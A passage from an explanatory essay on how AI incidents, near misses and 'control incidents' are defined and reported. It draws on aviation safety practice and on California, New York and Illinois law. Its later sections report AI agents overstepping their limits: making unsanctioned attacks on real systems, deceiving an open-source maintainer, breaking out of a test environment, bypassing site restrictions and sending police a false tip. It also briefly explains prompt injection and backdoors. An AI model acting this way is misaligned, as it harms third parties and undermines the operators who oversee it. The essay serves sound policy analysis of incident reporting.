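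AI has no obvious equivalent of 500 feet. A few kinds of event could have one, such as the minutes left before a payment would have gone through or the approvals left before a drug order reached a patient. For the ship, the best measure might be that the aircraft were already in the air. These measures would let people compare similar events, but not a drug order with a military operation.

### Confidential reporting at NASA

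Most near misses become known only if someone involved describes them. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

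The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this crash. It accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others, and had received more than two million by 2023, as Wei and Heim note. The FAA funds the system but has NASA run it, because NASA cannot fine anyone or take away a pilot's licence. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

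That slip has legal value. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about the violation

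The protection mainly removes a pilot's reason to hide an honest mistake. It is much narrower than amnesty, because the FAA can still record the violation, and it does not cover a pilot who flies drunk or crashes.

Wei and Heim call this system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but found that it is hard to copy. The US Federal Railroad Administration modelled a close-call programme on it, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An independent operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to attract and keep companies. In aviation, by contrast, airlines and their unions had helped build the programmes and had reasons to keep them going.

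### What a default rule does to the categories

Merging records can erase careful categories. The FlightFinder corpus combines 279,485 aviation events from 128 sources, each with its own terms for what happened. Kolomiiets kept a short list of accepted values and gave everything else the default label "accident", rather than translating each source's terms separately. About 99% of the records ended up with that label.

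Many of those labels are probably right, because US accident investigators supplied 60.8% of the source records and their database consists of accidents and selected incidents. But the rule would also label a close call an accident if it was filed under an unfamiliar term. Anyone comparing accidents with near misses in the totals would find almost no near misses and might conclude that aviation rarely has them. Kolomiiets discloses the rule and keeps a link to each original source, so a careful user can recover the distinction, though a journalist who downloads the totals might not.

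AI databases could easily repeat this mistake. The AI Incident Database would class the catch at (b) as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. If someone merged the two collections and mapped every "incident" to "harm", the pharmacist's catch would be recorded as an injury to a patient. Keeping the outcome in a separate field from the event type would prevent this, as would a default of "unknown".

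### Whether the records prevent accidents

According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studies its failures. That explanation is plausible, but the figure can't show how much near-miss reporting contributed, because over the same period airlines also adopted better engines, realistic simulators and systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and traffic.

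Individual cases are better evidence. The TWA crash is persuasive because the missing information was so specific. A warning could have corrected the misunderstanding on that one approach. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that NASA's system has revealed hazards that no other source did.

Changes in the number of reports are harder to interpret. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 study for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. But a fall in *reported* near misses might mean only that staff have stopped reporting. Kolomiiets summarises research finding that accidents in US commercial aviation help to predict later voluntary reports. Pilots may write more reports after a crash because it has made them more alert, even if flying is no more dangerous. A regulator that treated the extra reports as a sign of danger would then be punishing honest reporting.

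#### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers have often assumed a fixed ratio between near misses and serious accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If that ratio held and near misses had the same causes as serious accidents, a factory that halved its near misses would also halve its deaths.

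Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the files behind them have not survived. His claim was also narrower than its later use, since it concerned similar accidents to the same person. In 1969 Frank Bird studied a much larger set of industrial accidents and got a different ratio, with 600 harmless events for each serious injury. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm, but they also cite a hospital study in which harmless events outnumbered harmful ones by only about four or five to one.

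The greater problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The refinery's low rate of ordinary workplace injuries had reassured managers, but preventing slips and cut fingers does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. Similarly, a company that greatly reduced its chatbot's wrong answers about opening hours would learn almost nothing about whether the chatbot might help someone make a weapon.

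There is still a case for recording near misses. A near miss is informative if it shares a cause with the accident people want to prevent, as United's did with TWA's. But there is little support for the fixed ratio, and therefore for any forecast that turns a count of AI near misses into an expected number of deaths.

#### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, then examined records of earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when they were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were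 less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The NTSB also found that in the years before the collision, from 2011 to 2024, at least one plane a month received a cockpit warning to take evasive action because of a helicopter. In January 2026, the NTSB's findings on the probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the data already available.

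This case supports both sides of the argument. The records correctly showed what the danger was and where, which critics of near-miss data might not expect. But they did not prevent the collision, because nobody with the power to move the helicopter route acted on them. A long series of close calls can also reassure people, because each one ends safely. Psychologists have found the same reaction in experiments.

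It also shows that a ratio of near misses to accidents means little without a definition of "near". Before this collision, there were 15,214 close calls by the wider measure and 85 by the narrower one. Both numbers are correct, but the FAA could not have used either to predict how many more encounters would occur before a collision.

### Too many reports

The most common objection to near-miss reporting is that a broad legal duty to report could produce too many reports. Wei and Heim warn that complaints about products could crowd out reports about safety. Sidhu and colleagues describe a related problem inside companies, where automated monitors produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them.

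Part of the answer is a definition that excludes most errors. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. If a chatbot invents a cargo, for example, that is a near miss if a military command sends aircraft because of the answer, but not if nobody acts on it. Grading also helps, because an organisation can read every category A event closely and merely count those in category D.

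Wei and Heim studied nine industries, ranging from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. They found that reporting was generally compulsory for serious harm, such as deaths and major injuries, but tended to be voluntary for near misses. A voluntary system can have a lower reporting threshold because nobody breaks the law by leaving out a doubtful case.

They also warn against vague thresholds. When US road-safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety. When some state laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the key had been stolen too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A company that wanted to avoid reporting near misses under a compulsory rule would have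 even more room to argue, because it could always say that some other safeguard would have worked.

Voluntary reporting has the opposite weakness, since it depends on goodwill. It also depends on reaching the right people. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7%. For the dosing software, a form open only to developers would exclude the pharmacist, and a form open only to hospitals might exclude an engineer who had seen the same fault elsewhere.

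Automated monitoring would not remove the need for people who report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses.

### Near misses per what?

A count of near misses means little unless we know how often people used the system. Ten caught overdoses would be alarming if a hospital had used the software for 100 orders, and much less so if it had used it for ten million. The NTSB could compare the 15,214 close encounters around the Washington airport with 944,179 commercial flight operations, about one for every 62, but AI databases usually have no figure for total use.

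Even aviation has this problem. The FlightFinder corpus has no data on flights or hours flown, and Kolomiiets notes that other agencies collect those numbers under varying definitions. For AI, it is unclear what unit of use to count. It could be a conversation, a completed task or an hour of an agent's work, and a company could choose the one that made its product look safest. Outsiders also generally don't have the usage data that companies have.

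The objection is decisive against ranking companies by their number of near misses. A firm that encourages reporting would look worse than one that discourages it, and a popular product would look worse than an obscure one. NASA similarly warns that the voluntary reports in its own database cannot show how common a problem is.

This objection is much weaker against using near misses to find faults. The pharmacist needs only one wrong order to show that the software recommends ten times the right dose, and the manufacturer can fix the fault without knowing how often it occurs. United didn't need a denominator to warn TWA about the ridge, either.

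### Legal exposure

Companies have a reason not to look for near misses, because lawyers can use a record of them against the company. If the dosing software later caused a death, a manufacturer that had heard about the pharmacist's catch and done nothing would be in a worse legal position than one that had never asked about near misses.

The people involved have similar worries. Kolomiiets mentions interviews in which pilots operating in Greece gave fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers as reasons not to report incidents. Wei and Heim found that such fears can persist even when reports are anonymous. The analyst who sent the false report about the Chinese ship would have had the same kinds of reasons to keep quiet.

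Aviation's response is **no-blame reporting**, in which people can report honest mistakes without being punished. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they did no harm. They also found that few systems both help people learn and hold them accountable, because the threat of a fine deters the reports that learning requires. They suggest that doing both may require separate systems. In the hospital example, the manufacturer would still have to report the death at (d) to a regulator, and the pharmacist could report the catch at (b) to a body with no power to fine anyone.

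Confidentiality would be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so removing a name and a flight number may be enough to hide who made a mistake. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a description of how one failed could identify its maker. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete fiercely, are already reluctant to share technical information and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

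Immunity could also be abused if it were extended to AI companies. NASA's system mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, but a company with the same protection could report a known fault, leave it in place and then cite the report as evidence of good faith. The FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations and does not apply to accidents. A comparable rule for AI could prevent this abuse by protecting the first report of a near miss but not a decision to keep selling the software unchanged.

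## The view that reporting should start at catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers only a few kinds of event, most of which involve death or injury. This high bar reflects the view that officials should concentrate on the worst events, even if companies can then leave lesser ones unreported.

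### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its reporting duty applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

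- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it)

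A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
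- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The number 50 therefore matters less than it seems to. One injured person is enough if the injury results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The deception clause doesn't require any injury, so it can cover an event before it does harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, says the California and New York laws require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That overstates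 the threshold for a loss of control and understates it for a catastrophic risk, which must have done actual harm.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, although the office doesn't have to review them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

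### What the law says about stolen weights

California's clause on model weights covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same words. Commentators often misstate the clause. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable under the Illinois law and doesn't mention injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the California clause as if property damage were also enough.

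In July 2025, an earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to report the theft or unauthorised modification of weights if it could lead to safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. An amendment on 5 September narrowed this by requiring that someone be hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

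The change matters because a thief with the weights has full control of the model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a person could train away its safeguards. If someone steals a model's weights in January, removes the safeguards, and sells the result to a criminal who uses it to injure ten people in June, the developer has nothing to report under SB 53 until the injuries occur. It then has 15 days from discovering the incident, but it may never learn that the criminal used its model. The EU's voluntary code sets a five-day limit for reporting stolen weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

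The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. Read literally, it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so a theft that merely threatens lives would not trigger it. The legislators' own analysis seems to describe a broader rule. In its example, a developer that detects its model has helped to make a bioweapon must notify law enforcement immediately. If nobody has yet released the weapon, it is hard to see which of the four kinds of incident would apply.

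### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a much wider law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

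But companies did not have to wait for 100 casualties before reporting. Four other kinds of event counted as a "safety incident" if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights "escaped"
- technical or administrative controls suffered a critical failure
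- someone used a model without authorisation

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version replaced the act's earlier definitions with California's, almost word for word. Companies will have less to report, even though the casualty threshold fell from 100 to just over 50, because most of the events that had counted as evidence of risk now count only if they injure someone.

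The 72-hour deadline stayed in the law, although Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls it one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Every frontier developer must report, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

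Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It uses the same definitions as California's law and a 72-hour deadline like New York's.

| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if they lead to death or injury | Reportable if they show increased risk | Reportable if they lead to death or injury | Reportable if they lead to death or injury |
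| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

It is less clear when companies must start reporting in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the core requirements, including incident reports. The Act sets that date for the safety frameworks and audits, but its section on incident reports has no start date of its own, so companies may have to report incidents sooner.

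California's newer laws do not change SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, deal with independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The legislature's digest of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes a system for approving the organisations that assess AI models and contains no new definition. A third law, SB 1119, requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). It addresses deaths that happen one at a time, which SB 53 mostly does not cover.

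All three states' reporting laws also allow officials to let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least roughly as strict. Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026.

### How many casualties make a mass-casualty event?

The San Francisco Public Press calls an event that reaches SB 53's threshold a "mass-casualty event". The law's definitions don't use that phrase, which has a different meaning in emergency medicine. The World Health Organization has defined a mass-casualty incident as one that produces more patients at one time than local resources can manage using routine procedures. The OECD's definition of "AI disaster" uses a similar test.

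Some emergency services also classify incidents by the number of victims, so that dispatchers can send enough ambulances before anyone knows how the hospitals are coping. Crews in Florida, for example, have used a scale that starts at five victims and reaches its top level above 1,000.

AI companies have set much higher figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe. These companies were deciding which dangers might justify holding back a model, not which events to report. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so they must also consider its lower figure.

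The number 50 has no deep justification. SB 53 used 100 until the September 2025 amendment. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, where the figure came from and said it seemed like a lot. Wiener's communications director later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." That is fair, since any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but the choice can still determine how an event is classified.

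In the hospital example, case (e), a fault in the dosing system kills sixty patients across many hospitals. The table compares this with sixty deaths in one night at a single small hospital.

| Test | Sixty deaths in one night at one small hospital | Sixty deaths over a year at many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Met | Met, if the deaths count as a single incident |
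| At least 100 dead or seriously injured | Not met, unless at least 40 others suffer serious injuries | Not met, unless at least 40 others suffer serious injuries |
| More patients than local services can manage | Almost certainly met | Probably not met |
| Thousands dead or gravely injured | Not met | Not met |
| SB 53's full definition of catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |

Suppose the dosing software in the last row runs on a frontier model, so that SB 53 applies to the model's developer. The developer would still have no duty under SB 53 to report the sixty deaths, or even 6,000. Sixty deaths exceed the threshold, but the model only gave bad advice, which doctors and nurses followed. It didn't evade anyone's control or help anyone make a weapon, and the hospital staff were there to oversee it. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the term wouldn't ordinarily cover a wrong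 dose.

Newsom had raised a related problem in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment. SB 53 doesn't either.

SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether deaths spread over many hospitals would count as one incident. The law refers to "a single incident", and Gomez and colleagues note that it has no rule for combining related events. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, handles this better by requiring firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

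A numerical threshold is still more practical than a capacity test for deciding when developers must report. A company can count the deaths it knows about, but it can't easily tell whether a distant hospital has run out of beds. The capacity test is more useful to the emergency office that receives the report and has to decide whether to send help.

### The case for a high bar

Part of the argument for a high reporting threshold is the worry that a lower one would produce too many reports. In California, they would all go to an emergency-management office. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says governments need to know about critical incidents so they can intervene before these become catastrophes. An office that receives only a handful of reports a year can investigate each one.

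A high threshold for reporting also puts little burden on companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach", and one aim listed in the law's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies. Wiener argued at a hearing that light regulation also protects innovation, because a disaster in an unregulated industry would provoke a much harsher reaction.

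The duty is also fairly clear, at least where it depends on injuries, because a company knows more or less what counts as 51 people being dead or seriously hurt. But a developer still has to decide whether its model contributed "materially" to the deaths, and whether an act of deception shows "materially increased" risk.

Perhaps the strongest argument is political, because a law with a high bar for reporting may have been the only one that could pass. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after fierce opposition from industry, and SB 53 passed after its supporters had narrowed it. SB 53 also gives officials other sources of information. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Woodside calls these transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" that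 can help shape later regulation.

### Objections after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this, according to Booth, who quotes two critics of the state laws. Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the think tank LawAI, said the bar for reporting was so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but the final version lets companies hide such events. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others.

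Bores is probably right about the earlier version. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of controls, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach showed an increased risk of critical harm. That version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, which would have been before July. The final version doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it could not have required a report in July 2026 even with a lower reporting threshold.

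Arnold's objection is strongest where the law is supposed to give early warning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The clause on stolen weights can't do that, because it requires a report only after someone has been hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities.

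The usual reasons for requiring harm before an incident must be reported are also weak for stolen model weights. A company can often verify the theft from its own records, without guessing what might have happened next. There could be too many reports if opening the wrong file counted as an incident, but a rule limited to weights that had left the company's control would prevent that. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that SB 53 would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

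Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions that together justify requiring a report before any harm occurs. There must be little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm without action, and no single organisation that can see both the danger and its results. A stolen frontier model could easily meet all three, the last because the developer would see the theft while a hospital or police force elsewhere would see the victims.

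The high threshold also excludes moderately serious harm. Gomez and colleagues cite a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They prefer DORA's graduated thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. These thresholds would give regulators far more reports to read, but each is easy to measure.

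Supporters of the state laws can reply that other rules cover ordinary harm. This is partly true in the hospital case, where a drug or device regulator might investigate the deaths, but it is less convincing for a new kind of harm that no regulator is responsible for. Woodside acknowledged in 2025 that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". If so, it is risky to define catastrophe by a short list of things a model might do.

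Legislators could revise the list, but the process will be slow. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must each year recommend updates to three of SB 53's definitions, which concern the models and developers the law covers. The three do not include "critical safety incident" or its 50-person threshold. The offices that receive reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws, but their first annual reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

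## The view that the system's behaviour defines the event

An AI agent can break its operator's rules without hurting anyone. Definitions that require harm exclude such an event, and so does California's SB 53, except in its clause on models that deceive their developers. In October 2026, three US agencies gave these events their own name. The agencies' definition depends on whether the agent did something significant that nobody had told it to do.

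### Control incidents and control near-misses

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the phrase, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. National Law Review (2026) sets out the guidance's three main terms:

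- A **control incident** is an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the task or to ensure human oversight.
- A **control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".
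- An **uninstructed** action is one that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take.

None of these definitions mentions harm. The pharmacist's catch at (b) was a near miss because a patient nearly got an overdose, whereas a control near-miss is an event in which an agent nearly broke its limits. If an agent does break its limits but harms nobody, the event is still a full control incident, though the OECD would call it a hazard at most.

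The word "implicit" matters because no operator can list everything an agent should not do. A hospital that lets an agent order drugs might not think to forbid it from emailing a patient's employer. "Significant" presumably excludes small deviations, but the definition sets no threshold. The guidance's examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the exploitation of a weakness that human error introduced. The last example means that an event can still be a control incident when the operator's own mistake made it possible.

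The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. The agencies ask organisations to meet their legal duties first, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then to share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is meant for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. But National Law Review expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, so they may come to matter well beyond that audience.

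### The AI system as the source

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to, the agent's operator has had a control incident and the other company has had a cybersecurity incident.

Five months earlier, NIST had proposed a different division in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at one of its workshops. An **AI cybersecurity incident** is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. An **AI-induced incident** is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This second category includes misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help develop a bioweapon, and malfunctions that involve no disobedience,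 such as a chatbot inventing facts or encouraging a user's delusions.

An agent can exceed its instructions without any attack on the AI system or any harm, so many control incidents fit neither category. NIST's later plans are somewhat broader. It is considering guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that *may* cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

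The table applies both sets of terms to a variation on the hospital example, in which an AI agent places drug orders itself and a pharmacist must approve each one.

| What happens | Is anyone harmed? | October 2026 guidance | May 2026 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders ten times the right dose, the pharmacist approves it and the patient dies | Yes | Not a control incident | AI-induced incident |
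| An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, and the agent orders an overdose that the pharmacist stops | No | Not a control incident | AI cybersecurity incident |
| The agent sends the right dose to the ward without the pharmacist's approval | No | Control incident, if significant | Neither |
| The agent tries to do the same, but the ordering software blocks it | No | Probably a control near-miss | Neither |

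### Why malicious prompts do not count

The referral letter is an example of **prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The guidance treats whatever the agent then does as instructed, even though the instructions came from the attacker. It treats a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model, the same way.

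It is sensible to separate incidents by cause because, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, different causes may require different investigations even when the results look similar. After a prompt injection, investigators need to find the attacker and work out how the injected text reached the agent. If nobody gave the agent the instruction, they need to look at its training and the task it was set. If a count mixed the two, developers would also learn little from it about how often their agents exceed instructions unprompted.

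The distinction may be hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, which argues that an agent's intent is often unknown at the time. Investigators have only the account it used, its permissions and a log of its actions.

The definition depends on who directed the action, so investigators do not need to know what the agent intended. But they may not know who directed it if they have not yet found the hidden text. They could record what the agent did straight away and mark the cause as unknown until they have checked.

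Intent is much harder to establish, even with plenty of time. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer. Anthropic found that only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning included the possibility that the computer belonged to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the computer as a target built for the exercise, and 21% as a real machine that was still part of the exercise.

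This looks like a mistake, although a model's later answers are weak evidence of what it believed at the time. The October definition has the advantage of leaving out intent, so the event would probably be a control incident whatever the model believed.

### The AI Security Institute's 19 actions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a clear example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity evaluation that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

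In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI called this a "serious incident" in the ordinary sense. It would not be one under the EU's AI Act, whose definition requires harm. AISI also said that no model had escaped its test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break into its other systems.

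It is fair to distinguish "escape", which describes where an agent went, from "unsanctioned", which describes what it did, because an agent can behave badly without leaving the space its operator has given it.

The event fits the October definition of a control incident only because that definition includes implicit limits. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits. Some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, which weakens the possible objection that AISI had practically invited the behaviour. The guidance also does not treat an operator's mistake as an excuse.

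The number of control incidents is less clear. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. A database could reasonably record 19 events, ten or one. AISI had also switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the ten runs out of 122 are not a failure rate for ordinary products.

The definition is also hard to apply when agents instruct each other. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the instructions in them. Those instructions did not come from the operator, so whether the later agents' actions were "uninstructed" depends on whether another AI agent counts as an "adversarial source". If it does, agents could stop an event from being a control incident by giving each other instructions, which would be odd.

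### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 describes less serious events. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Claude models interacted with real websites in unintended ways during evaluations and internal use. They ran commands on a university's server, submitted forms to government agencies, obtained data that normally costs money and got around limits on Anthropic's own tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged it as spam, and it never reached investigators.

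People have labelled these events very differently. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and judged the real-world impact minimal. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, called them minor violations in the headline of *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body that oversees AI, called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

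"Persistence" is usually a compliment, while "fraudulent" suggests an intent to deceive. Anthropic's reading of the police case was that Claude seemed to be making up example content. "Control incident" is more neutral than either word, but it still takes judgement to apply:

- In one test, Haiku's instructions were to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This broke an explicit instruction, apparently by mistake.
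- In the police case, the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Haiku broke an implicit limit at most.
- The charge for the public data was a limit set by the website's owner, whereas the definition covers limits set by the agent's operator. The event counts only if Anthropic implicitly expected its models to respect other people's charges, as it presumably did.

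All three also have to be "significant". The false tip probably is, since it could have misled a murder investigation, but the repeated form might not be.

### People outside the test

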